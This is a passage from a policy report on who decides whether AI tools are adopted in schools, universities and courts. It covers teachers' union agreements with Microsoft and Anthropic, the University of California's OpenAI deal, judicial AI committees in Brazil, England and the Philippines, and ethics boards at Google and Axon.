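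The first two clauses in the table would let a college adopt a tool that teaches badly, as long as nobody lost a job over it. Students may still benefit, because a college that must employ a person for every course is less likely to replace teachers with software. Illinois state law provides a similar protection, which also covers colleges without a union. A community college there may not use AI instead of a teacher as the only source of instruction in a course.

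### Faculty governance

University professors claim a right to a say over teaching and research, with or without a union. In a 1966 statement on college government, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) gave the faculty primary responsibility for the curriculum, teaching methods and research. Under the statement, governing boards and presidents should overrule the faculty on these matters only in rare cases, and should explain why. As written, this is stronger than anything in the table of contracts, but a university has to follow these principles only if it has put them into its own rules.

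The AAUP's July 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, suggests that administrations seldom treat AI as one of these matters. The association surveyed about 500 members on nearly 200 campuses, and roughly seven in ten said that administrators overwhelmingly led decisions about AI, with little meaningful input from faculty, staff or students. AAUP members who answer its surveys probably care more than most professors about faculty governance, so the share in the whole profession may be lower. The report's recommendations include better faculty oversight and more openness about which AI systems a university is adopting.

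At the University of California, the administration and faculty disagreed about what kind of decision they faced. The university's regents have delegated authority over courses and curricula to its Academic Senate, which gives professors there an unusually formal right to decide these matters. In November 2026 the university nevertheless signed a deal with OpenAI, for $1.2 million a year, to give students, faculty and staff on its ten campuses access to ChatGPT and coding tools. The Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026) reports that the Academic Council, made up of the Senate's leaders, learned of the pending deal on 21 October. On 30 October it wrote to the university's president, James Milliken, that it did not oppose AI but had questions, and asked him to delay.

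Milliken went ahead, and replied that offering the tools "in no way mandates their use" and did not establish academic policy. Greg Leazer, who teaches information studies at the Los Angeles campus, called the purchase "a significant new academic policy masquerading as a procurement issue". The disagreement matters because the Senate has authority over academic policy and the administration has authority over purchases.

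Both men have a point. No professor has to use ChatGPT, and she can still forbid it in her course. Many students already had personal accounts, and Milliken argued that the university's version would protect their privacy better. But a professor who assigns take-home essays now teaches students whose university has given them all a program that can write those essays. She may have to redesign her course, even though its official description is the same. In that sense the purchase did affect teaching, and the Senate had a reasonable claim to more than nine days' consideration and a letter. Susannah Scott, a chemist who chairs the Senate, told the newspaper that the concerns remained unresolved. Although professors have formal authority over the curriculum, here they only gave advice and received a written reply.

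### The agreement with Microsoft

The AFT has also tried bargaining with suppliers. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a contract of about 30 pages with Microsoft. The academy is a training centre for teachers in New York that the AFT set up with AI companies. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed the contract on 7 September and announced it two days later with Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's 200,000-member New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers. Microsoft doesn't employ the teachers, so this is an ordinary commercial contract and labour law does not apply to it.

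Most of its ten principles concern data. Microsoft may not train AI on pupils' or teachers' data, even with names removed, except for narrow safety purposes such as detecting threats of self-harm or security breaches. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, and must report a suspected breach within 72 hours. It may use "telemetry", technical records of how people use the products with identifying details removed, to improve its products, but not to train generative models. Sparks notes that removing those details may not keep people anonymous, because current AI models can often identify someone by combining scattered facts. Nobody has yet tested this on pupils' data.

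Under other terms, Microsoft may not give pupils companion chatbots, which simulate friendship. Features that let an AI act for a pupil outside Microsoft's own systems stay off unless an administrator turns them on. Districts must also be able to switch products off by grade, age or purpose.

The protection against automated grading is weaker than it first appears. Microsoft's AI must let a person review or approve any decision it makes for teachers or pupils, but whether anyone does so depends on the school. The specific forbidden uses, including grading without human review and automatic placement in ability groups, are listed as something the academy will teach.

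Despite its broad title, the contract also applies only to generative AI products designed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose software for office work, communication or search, even if a school has a licence for it. If a district gives its pupils the same AI assistant that Microsoft sells to banks, the contract may not cover it.

Under Principle 9, the customer's administrators control new features, and the customer is normally the district. A teacher who thinks a new feature will harm her pupils has to persuade someone in the district office to turn it off, although the principle opens with the claim that "educators, not vendors" decide how these products develop in classrooms.

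The academy itself has something closer to a power of approval. Before it starts a pilot with real data, its privacy officer must confirm 25 items on a checklist, including tests of data export and a review of the product's known failures. The academy may also withhold approval or suspend use until Microsoft supplies evidence on fairness and accessibility. These powers appear to cover only the academy's own use of the products, since the agreement places no duties on districts.

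Within a year, Microsoft must also fund a peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of pupils. The academy or an independent university chooses the researchers, and Microsoft may not influence or delay what they publish. Few teachers or districts could afford such a study. The study is about equity and accessibility, though, so it might not detect the loss of learning seen in the Turkish tutoring trial.

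### How a district adopts it, and what it can do about a breach

Under the text of the agreement, a district must opt in by asking Microsoft to add the protections to an existing contract, and Microsoft must offer a simple process for this. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Smith went further at the announcement, saying the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district did anything. Microsoft's fact sheet on the agreement, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, is closer to the text. It says that the company makes the protections "available" from that date and that districts "can add them". A district that wants to be sure of its rights would be safer getting them in writing.

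A district with these terms in its contract can end it over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, and can seek damages. The academy or the AFT can also remove Microsoft from the standard and announce the removal publicly if talks between senior representatives fail and the company doesn't fix the problem. Either can go to court sooner to stop continuing harm. Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, and the agreement lapses after two years unless both sides renew it. Removal doesn't cancel promises already written into a district's contract, which is another reason for a district to opt in.

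Mother Jones, an American magazine, pointed out that the agreement sets no fixed deadline for fixing a breach, only a "reasonable" period. When its reporter asked Smith what would happen if Microsoft took too long, he referred to the remedies in each district's contract and added that most people just want the problem fixed. The criticism is fair for most of the promises, but a security addendum requires Microsoft to fix serious flaws found in annual security testing within 30 days.

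Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* reports a broader objection from Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay. He welcomed the unions' effort but argued that the deal avoids the question of whether pupils should use AI products in school at all. Fairplay wants a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. Golin also thinks schools cannot enforce such a contract and that regulators should do it. A small district with no lawyer on its staff is unlikely to sue Microsoft. But without the agreement it would have had to rely on Microsoft's standard terms. Weingarten, too, wants the protections in law.

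### The agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic joined the standard on 10 November, the day of the announcement (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). The National Academy for AI Instruction used the same template, and the opening terms match Microsoft's, including the definitions, two-year period and opt-in process.

The two agreements differ most in what they cover in practice. Microsoft sells products that pupils use, whereas Anthropic's agreement covers only Claude for Teachers, which has no tools for pupils, so its ban on companion chatbots for pupils has little effect. According to Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026), the agreement also doesn't necessarily cover educational tools that other companies build on Claude. A pupil could therefore use Claude through another company's homework app without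 any protection from this contract.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the union's press release, reports that the standard applies automatically to existing district agreements for Claude for Teachers. Education Week reports that districts will have to opt in when they sign future licences, and that human review of grading, discipline and class placement depends on how districts train their staff, not on the program itself. Microsoft's agreement has the same weakness.

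Some critics doubt that Anthropic should be collecting this information. In a piece carried by the National Education Policy Center, one commentator objected that teachers had to upload pictures of their staff IDs to prove their identity, and that Anthropic encouraged them to upload class lists, test data and attendance records. The agreement limits what Anthropic may do with such data, but leaves teachers to decide whether to upload them, subject to any rules their district has made.

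The AFT is still negotiating with OpenAI and has no agreement with Google or Meta. Education Week reports that in November Google demanded that schools accept pupils' use of AI if they wanted to keep using its search and document tools. A district whose pupils already write and store their work in Google's software can hardly refuse, and its teachers are even less able to.

### Who pays for the academy

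The academy that signed these agreements depends on money from AI companies. It began in July 2025 as a five-year, $23 million partnership between the AFT and three developers. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million (partly in technical help) and Anthropic $500,000. The academy aims to have trained more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive, a news site about schools.

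This creates a conflict of interest. If Microsoft broke its promises, the academy would have to publicly accuse its largest funder. The standard also comes up for renewal in 2028, when the academy will still need the companies' money. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (August 2025), a compilation for union members, complained that neither the partnership's contracts nor a full account of the money was public.

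The union's conduct since then is some evidence against the suspicion that the companies have bought its support. Sparks (2026) recounts that the AFT wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies in 2025. By May 2026 Weingarten was calling for a ban in elementary schools on AI that pupils use directly, which is against the interests of companies selling such products. The privacy standard is public, and the AFT can remove a company from it without waiting for the academy. Districts can also enforce their own contracts whatever the union thinks.

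Both agreements rely on trained teachers to keep a person in charge of grades and discipline. A course that AI companies pay for may spend more time on how to use their products carefully than on when to refuse them. Outsiders could judge this more easily from the academy's teaching materials than from its list of funders.

### New York's moratorium

Elected officials made the most restrictive decisions of 2026. In early September New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of AI in the country's largest school system. Mother Jones reports that it covers elementary and middle schools, but according to Sparks it also covers most high schools. The Los Angeles school district also restricted generative AI for all its pupils for the 2026–27 school year.

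Teachers influenced New York's decision but did not make it. In *AFT, UFT and Microsoft Announce 'National AI Safety & Privacy Standard'*, the American Federation of Teachers says the city adopted the union's framework for the younger years, and lists Los Angeles among the places that have adopted a similar one. The union has an interest in claiming credit, and teachers were not the only people pressing for a ban. Gioino reports that more than 250 child-safety experts and groups had called for a moratorium in April.

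The professors in California asked for much less, only a delay, and did not get it. New York's teachers had no vote either, but they succeeded largely because many parents wanted the same thing and the mayor answers to voters. If he changes his mind, the teachers have no formal means of keeping the moratorium in place.

A moratorium also keeps out good tools along with bad ones. It would exclude both the plain chatbot that lowered exam scores in Turkey and the version with teachers' safeguards, which did not lower them. Mulgrew supports New York's moratorium and has proposed that teachers already trained in AI review the products before the city considers lifting it, and that teachers decide what suits each grade. Teachers would then help approve products before the city buys them. If the academy trained those reviewers, though, AI companies would have helped pay to train the people judging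 their products.

### A legal right in Germany

German law gives staff a stronger position than any of the American contracts the AFT quotes. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, and it can overrule the council. The act covers private schools, but most German teachers work for the state. Their elected staff councils have similar rights under each state's law, though in many cases the government makes the final decision.

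If a school wanted a marking program that recorded how long each teacher spent on every essay, staff representatives could delay it until they had agreed on who may see those records. Their claim against a chatbot that taught fractions badly but kept no records about teachers would be much weaker, because the right exists to protect employees from surveillance. At private schools, the act also limits the council's rights where they conflict with the school's educational purpose, the area teachers know most about.

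The right also may not apply when staff use their own accounts. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see what they typed, so the court found no monitoring for the council to approve. A staff council would probably have no monitoring to approve either if a teacher opened a free account at home.

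## Who approves AI in the courts?

A German staff council can hold up a school's software because the software might monitor employees. Judges have a stronger claim over the tools in their courts, because most democracies write judicial independence into their constitutions or laws. Doctors can complain if a health minister orders hospitals to use a scheduling program, but judges ordered by a justice minister to use a program that recommends sentences could reply that he had no right to interfere in their decisions. Ministers accept at least part of this argument. In December 2025, a member of the British Parliament asked what the government had done to assess AI in the courts. The justice minister Baroness Levitt began her answer by pointing out that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025).

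Judicial independence doesn't determine who pays for the software, and in many countries a ministry does. It also doesn't determine which judges should approve it, since a trial judge may want to be free from her senior colleagues' control as well as the minister's. Brazil, England and the Philippines have answered that second question differently.

### Brazil's committee

The National Council of Justice supervises the administration of Brazil's courts. The president of the country's Supreme Federal Court leads it. Nine of its 15 members are judges, and the others include two lawyers and two prosecutors. The council's Resolution 615 of March 2025 created a national committee on AI in the judiciary, with 14 full members and 13 alternates.

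Ten of the full members can vote. Two are council members, one of whom chairs the committee and has the casting vote. The others are seven judges, drawn from different branches of the courts, the judicial training schools and the judges' associations, and one member of the council's staff. The other four full members represent the bar, the prosecutors, the public defenders and civil society, and may speak but not vote.

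Judicial independence is one possible reason for this division. Prosecutors and defence lawyers argue cases in front of these judges, so a prosecutor who could vote on the tool that summarises evidence would have some control over the court trying her case. This reason hardly applies to civil society. *Portaria Presidência Nº 270* (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, 2025), an order by the council's president, gave the full civil society seat to the Supreme Federal Court's technology secretary and made a law professor her alternate. The secretary, the first to hold the seat, presumably has the expertise in AI or information technology that the resolution prefers, but she works for a court and so is not much of an outsider. The president appoints all the members, though he may ask the bar or the defenders to suggest names.

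### What the committee can decide

The court that builds or buys a tool rates its risk and enters it in Sinapses, a national register. Most tools do not need the committee's approval. High-risk tools include those that weigh evidence, classify facts as crimes or reach conclusions about how the law applies to a case. Transcription, summaries and draft texts that a judge supervises and finishes count as low risk. For a high-risk tool, the court must assess the effects on fundamental rights, publish the findings and keep auditing the tool.

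Courts could easily disagree about a tool's risk level. Suppose a court buys a program that drafts rulings on tenants' claims against landlords and suggests how much compensation to award. The court might call it a drafting aid, which is low risk, but a tenant's lawyer could argue that it calculates damages, which is high risk. The committee can reclassify the program, on its own initiative or in response to a reasoned request, and can order an impact assessment. It must give reasons and respect the courts' autonomy as far as possible. It can also order audits, restrict the commercial chatbots that judges use, and set a deadline for a court to correct a breach.

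A court needs the committee's permission in advance only for high-risk facial recognition or biometric analysis systems. It must submit a plan that covers, among other things, how it will reduce racial bias. For other systems, the committee's main powers let it correct what a court has already decided.

The council's plenary, the meeting of all its members, can confirm, change or take over any of the committee's decisions, on its own initiative or on request. Lawyers and prosecutors do vote there, as council members. A bar association that loses an argument in the committee can therefore take it to the plenary, where lawyers hold two of the fifteen votes.

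The committee cannot approve certain uses. Brazilian courts may not use a system whose results people can't review or change, or one that ranks people by their behaviour, social status or traits to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible. They may not use biometric data to recognise emotions, such as fear in a witness's face. They also may not justify a decision with a prediction of crime or reoffending, which rules out what the sentencing judge did with Loomis's COMPAS scores. A court that finds it has been using a forbidden system must shut it down and record why.

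Individual judges have considerable freedom. A judge whose court offers no AI tool may subscribe to a commercial chatbot, provided that she has had training, protects confidential documents, avoids high-risk tasks and reports her use to the local oversight office. The court's computer system must log any use of generative AI in drafting a ruling, but the judge decides whether to mention it in the ruling itself. The losing party may therefore never learn that AI was used, even though the same resolution sets out the principle that people should be able to contest an AI system's results.

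### The committee's first months

The committee began work at a meeting on 30 September 2025. According to the minutes, Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Ata N. 2349177* (2025), its working group on risk and audits would give each court a protocol for analysing its own systems, rather than validate those systems itself. The members agreed to decide by simple majority, although they had no rules of procedure yet. They also planned a training course for judges, guidance on writing prompts, and a survey of the AI systems that courts were using.

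Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025), from the meeting on 7 November, notes that few courts were using Sinapses properly. Two days earlier, the committee had asked the courts what AI projects they had and given them ten days to answer. So the committee, which could reclassify any AI system in the Brazilian courts, did not yet have a reliable list of them. Some of the gap may have been temporary, because the resolution gave courts a year to make existing projects comply. The minutes of these two meetings record no decision to approve, refuse or reclassify a system.

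At its November meeting, the committee also considered two requests that affected lawyers. One was for courts to share their AI tools with the bar. The committee considered this premature until it had finished its survey and could offer a secure way to share them. The other came from the Attorney General's Office, which represents the federal government in court. The office wanted government lawyers included in the articles on impact assessments and on the committee's membership. The committee passed this request to a working group to consider later with other amendments.

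The council amended the membership article in March 2026. Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 674* (2026) raised the number of council members on the committee from two to three and reserved one of these seats for the member in charge of the council's own handling of personal data. If the other seats stayed as they were, the committee now has eleven votes. The amendment did not add the government lawyers or give anyone else a vote.

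### The steering group in England and Wales

The judges of England and Wales published their own rules on AI on 9 October 2026, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it a month before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. According to the legal news site Legal Cheek, in 2023 he became the first judge known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT, which he called "jolly useful", though he took full responsibility for the text.

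A central steering group chaired by the lead AI judge examines the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can go ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Legal Cheek quotes a statement describing the group as the "sole route for oversight of the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools", so the judges must approve even trials. An NHS clinical safety officer also has to sign off, but she works for the hospital, whereas the lead AI judge doesn't work for the minister.

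Judges may use only approved AI tools, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). These tools must store their data in the UK, protect it to the standard that large organisations expect, and have no access to the web. Judges must check and approve every output they use, and may not let AI decide a case, assess the evidence or replace their reasoning. Before writing their statement on AI use, the judges ran pilots on tasks such as summarising documents, transcribing hearings and building chronologies, partly to find out how much checking the outputs needed. These pilots matter more for litigants than the conditions on data, because turning off web access helps to keep confidential papers private but doesn't show whether a summary has left out the defendant's best point.

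The statement is the judges' own policy, not an act of Parliament. The judges can therefore change it at any time, which makes it harder to hold them to it, but a minister cannot change it.

The minister can also influence the choice of tools because his department pays for the courts. The government and the judiciary agreed a budget of £2.785 billion for courts and tribunals in 2026/27 (Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI*, 2026). In February 2026, the justice secretary, David Lammy, told a Microsoft event in London that the government would pilot AI for judges and legal advisers in magistrates' courts, as well as J-AI, an assistant that flags cases needing action and helps to schedule them. He said a national roll-out of J-AI would begin as soon as possible if the pilot worked (Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with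 AI*). In England and Wales, judges are responsible for deciding when and where a court hears a case, so a program that helps to schedule cases directly affects their work.

The October statement covers AI tools "used by or on behalf of the judiciary", so J-AI should now need the steering group's approval. The judges could refuse, but the Crown Court, which tries the most serious crimes, had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of 2025. If they turned down a tool that the government had announced and paid for, they would soon have to say how else they proposed to reduce the backlog. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the judges have formal authority over the tools, but the ministry's money and timetable may reduce their real authority.

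### Approval by the full Supreme Court in the Philippines

The Supreme Court of the Philippines adopted a framework for AI, which it calls "human-centered augmented intelligence", on 18 February 2026. No court may use an AI tool until the 15 justices, sitting as a full court, have approved it, and each tool must begin with a pilot. Inquirer's *SC* (2026) attributes this power to the Supreme Court's authority to make rules for all the country's courts and supervise their administration. The lawyer Angeline Olegario writes in *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence* that the justices decide case by case how far courts may use each tool.

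A permanent advisory committee, with members from the legal profession and related fields, helps the court assess risks, buy tools and monitor them. Its chair is Justice Marvic Leonen (Daily Tribune's *Leonen* (2026)), who also votes on the tools as a member of the court. According to Daily Guardian's *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules*, he and two other justices consulted judges, lawyers and academics on the framework.

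In the Philippines, the full court has close to sole authority, since no minister or council can overrule it. It also requires more of suppliers than the Wisconsin courts required of the company behind COMPAS. Outside developers must disclose their tool's underlying logic, limitations, safeguards and data models so that the judiciary can evaluate it, but a defendant might still not see the formula. Court staff who use AI must name the tool and its version and explain why and how far they used it, whereas a Brazilian judge does not have to disclose using AI. The Philippine rules on predictive AI are looser than Brazil's. They classify it as high risk but allow it as long as it is never the sole, primary or determinative basis for a ruling.

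By September 2026 the court had approved only one tool, Scriptix, which turns speech into text for court stenographers, Daily Tribune reported. Courts that tested it in 2023 and 2024 reported that transcription took half as long on average, with some saving up to 80% of the time. These are the courts' own figures and don't cover errors. The Supreme Court had authorised the purchase by June 2025, months before the framework existed, and no other tool had yet been approved under the new procedure.

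In a lecture, Leonen gave a reason for going slowly. He described a justice who relies on an AI's misreading of an earlier case. Later rulings cite that justice, others cite those rulings, and "what is wrong becomes a whole doctrine". An error in hospital software can harm many patients, but doctors don't have to follow an earlier diagnosis in the next case. Courts generally do follow a supreme court's reading of the law. This is a good reason to control AI strictly in the highest court's own work, but a weaker one for making a provincial trial judge wait for 15 justices before she can try a translation program. She is like a nurse whose hospital buys software centrally, except that the people deciding for her belong to her own profession. If the wait is too long, some of her staff may use a public chatbot without telling anyone.

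### Separate policies in the United States

No single body approves AI for American courts. The federal judiciary set up a task force, which issued interim guidance in July 2025 and went on to develop stronger rules, according to CDO Magazine's *Federal Courts Tap Task Force to Create Stronger AI Guidance* (2025). The interim guidance allows judges and staff to experiment with AI, warns them against handing it core judicial work such as deciding cases, and encourages each court to write its own policy. That October, two federal judges told the Senate that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained serious errors. The judges had withdrawn or replaced the orders after lawyers pointed out the mistakes.

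States have their own arrangements. Georgia turned a temporary task force into a standing committee, but its role is advisory. The Georgia Administrative Office of the Courts describes the committee's job as assessing risks and making recommendations. Separate state arrangements protect each court from a bad national choice, but they also leave a rural county court, like a small hospital, to judge a vendor's product without much help.

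American courts have tried to settle a different question nationally, the use of AI output as evidence. Under the federal rules, an expert witness may testify only if she has enough facts and reliably applies a reliable method to the case. If a party submits a computer's conclusion without calling an expert, the other side has nobody to cross-examine. Draft Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published in August 2025, would have held such output to the same standard as an expert's testimony.

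The American effort to write a rule on AI evidence has stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes this to worries about the burden on litigators, technology that moves faster than rule-making, and disagreement over how to define AI, and reports that officials are close to shelving the effort. Practising lawyers sit and vote alongside judges on the committee that drafts these rules, so they have more formal power here than Brazilian lawyers have over court tools. But protests from lawyers and judges have held up a rule that would have helped parties who face untested software. The worry about the burden is reasonable, since a poor defendant who wanted to rely on AI output would have had to meet the same standard as the prosecution. Without the rule, judges will keep deciding case by case under the existing rules. Even if a judge excludes a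 program's output from a trial, the police department that produced it can keep using the program.

### Where the judges' control ends

The police take statements, prosecutors choose which evidence to present, and probation officers write reports on offenders before a judge sentences them. The judge relies on this material, but organisations outside the courts choose the AI that helps produce it. Brazil's resolution applies only to the judiciary, and the English statement covers only tools that serve judges.

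In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice decides on AI for prisons and probation. Its *AI action plan for justice* (2025) put a Justice AI Unit under the ministry's chief AI officer and gave oversight to a ministry steering group, which is separate from the judges' group of the same name. Computer Weekly lists the group's members as senior leaders from policy, data, digital, security, staffing, legal affairs, risk, communications, the courts service, and the prison and probation service. The list does not include judges, defence lawyers or front-line probation officers. Within projects, the ministry's *AI governance framework* makes a technical lead responsible for buying and evaluating a tool, and a risk and compliance officer for deciding how much human oversight it needs.

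The ministry's most widely used example is Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes conversations between probation officers and offenders. At London Tech Week in June 2026, Lammy announced that every probation officer in England and Wales now had it. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* also quotes him as saying that trials had covered more than 150,000 meetings and saved 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. One officer reported finally having time to look at the person in the room, which is valuable in a service that depends on officers getting to know offenders.

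The ministry's published figures cover time but not mistakes. Suppose an offender says he never threatened his former partner, and the transcript leaves out "never". If the probation officer doesn't notice and copies the sentence into a report for the court, the judge will read an admission the man did not make, from a tool that no judge approved. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* lists the same tool as a pilot in courts and tribunals, where it records evidence and spoken decisions. A wider launch there should now need the judges' approval, whereas the ministry could give the tool to everyone in probation without it.

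Police forces in England and Wales mostly choose their own software, and each chief constable answers for how officers use it. The authorities barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November 2025 match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. A review later found that a police report that helped to justify the ban included an earlier match between Tel Aviv and West Ham, which Microsoft's assistant Copilot had invented. English judges also use Copilot, inside the judiciary's own secure system, which protects confidential papers, but Copilot could still invent facts there.

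Prosecutors decide for themselves too, since the Crown Prosecution Service is independent of the justice ministry. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, recommended in February 2026 that prosecutors use AI to analyse evidence and spot gaps in case files. Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026) reports that his review makes 135 recommendations and also suggests that police officers use AI when drafting witness statements. He warned against tools that predict what people will do, because they could be biased.

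The Civil Justice Council, an official body that advises on the civil courts, took a much stricter view of witness statements in November. It recommended that witnesses in civil cases declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements, because it wanted their evidence to be in their own words (Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026)). If the government followed both sets of advice, a witness to a broken software contract would have to make this declaration, while the police could use AI to help draft the statement of a witness to a stabbing. A criminal judge could still exclude a doubtful statement, but only if somebody noticed the problem and raised it.

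### What lawyers and scholars can do without a vote

Brazil gives outside lawyers the most detailed rights. The bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders can see a system's settings and its audit and monitoring reports, and courts should involve them in impact assessments where possible. If there are signs that a system violates people's rights, the bar, the prosecutors and other recognised bodies can also read the impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit. A public defender who suspected that a program was pushing her clients' appeals to the back of the queue could get the reports, ask the committee to reclassify the program, and take the matter to the plenary if the committee refused. She could not stop the program herself in the meantime. She would also have to know that the program existed, and courts had been neglecting the register where it should be listed.

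English lawyers have had more success with consultations. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council asked whether lawyers needed new rules for using AI to prepare court documents. Birss chaired the working group (Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*). Respondents broadly agreed that legal drafting needed no special rules, and the final report followed them. It rejected a general duty to declare AI use and a requirement to ask the court's permission (Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents*). Respondents disagreed about witness statements, and the council chose a declaration for those. The consultation did not cover people who represent themselves, but so many respondents raised the subject that the council called for urgent work on guidance for them.

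These responses clearly influenced the result. But the consultation covered the AI that lawyers use, where their experience is hard to ignore, and not the judges' own tools. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has so far had to rely on public criticism to influence the government's plans. It objected to Leveson's support for AI translation in hearings because a machine can miss a cultural nuance and misrepresent someone's evidence.

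The British law reform charity JUSTICE (2025) proposed that every AI project in the justice system should have a clear aim of improving access to justice, fair and lawful decisions, or openness to scrutiny, and that everyone involved in deploying it should have a duty to act responsibly. A tool that only saved money would not meet the first requirement. In India, the high courts of Kerala and Gujarat have each written an AI policy. *Justice in the time of algorithms*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald, argues that Indian courts' AI committees should include technologists, data protection specialists, ethicists and domain experts as well as judges. This is sensible, because a judge can know the law of evidence without knowing how often a transcription program mishears a regional accent.

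Some courts already consult people other than judges about AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation* describes an informal AI working group of lawyers and coroners at the Coroners Court in the Australian state of Victoria. A technology committee at the state's County Court reviewed a speech-to-text pilot, but the committee only advises the chief judge.

A defence lawyer can still resist an AI tool best through her own case. She can demand to know how the tool reached its result, ask the judge to exclude it, and appeal if he refuses. Loomis lost his appeal, but Wisconsin's judges have since had to follow the limits it set. This works less well against a tool that the court itself uses, because she may not know about it and because the judges ruling on it will be judging a system their senior colleagues approved. In the Philippines, the Supreme Court, which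 would hear her final appeal, allowed the tool itself.

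## How do these roles compare with ethics boards and safety review?

Ethics boards and safety reviewers also examine AI before deployment, alongside judges, nurses and teachers. Many institutions have an ethics board whose members, drawn from different backgrounds, review projects against general principles such as fairness, privacy and consent. Technology companies run safety reviews, in which technical staff test a system for dangerous abilities, misuse, security flaws and unreliable behaviour. A manager who already pays for both might ask what a panel of teachers would add to justify the delay.

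### Research ethics committees

In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors had spent 40 years observing syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Alabama without treating them, even after penicillin became the usual cure. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that led to today's institutional review boards, the American form of research ethics committee.

An American review board has at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no other connection to the institution. They read the study plan and consent forms to judge whether the risks to participants are as low as reasonably possible, whether the likely benefits justify those risks, whether the choice of participants is fair, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. The board can block a plan. Utah's medical board and the University of California's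 professors have no comparable power over AI.

But the power covers only research, which the federal rules define as systematic investigation that aims to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital that runs a trial of the pneumonia program to publish the results will generally need a board's approval. A hospital that uses the program in routine care usually won't, although its patients may face the same risks. Much research on ordinary classroom methods is exempt too. Even when boards review a study, under the rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. A board could therefore approve a trial of automatic essay marking without considering how ten years of it would change the way children write.

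An ethics board may bring in a specialist when a study lies outside its members' knowledge, but the specialist cannot vote. A professional decision right gives the specialist the vote.

### Two company boards

In March 2019 Google set up an outside council on the ethics of AI. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, introduced eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). They included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, the head of a drone company and a former American diplomat, but no practising doctor, schoolteacher or judge. They were to meet four times that year and advise Google on subjects such as facial recognition.

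Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reports that one member resigned on 30 March. On 1 April thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her comments about transgender people and immigration. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The argument was about who sat on the council, which had no power over any product. Google had picked every member, so employees could treat each choice as an endorsement.

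Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a more serious board. Its dozen members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members said the board had influenced Axon, which had kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrawn a tool that collected data from social media.

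The board then spent more than a year on a proposal to put Tasers on drones. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the members also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones linked to surveillance cameras in schools and other public places. The board had never evaluated that use. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported. By the following year, the company had bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

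The resignations probably did more to stop the drones than the vote did. But the members could resign only once, and afterwards they no longer saw what Axon was planning. A research ethics committee would have been in a stronger position, because it approves a particular study, and researchers need its approval again to do something different.

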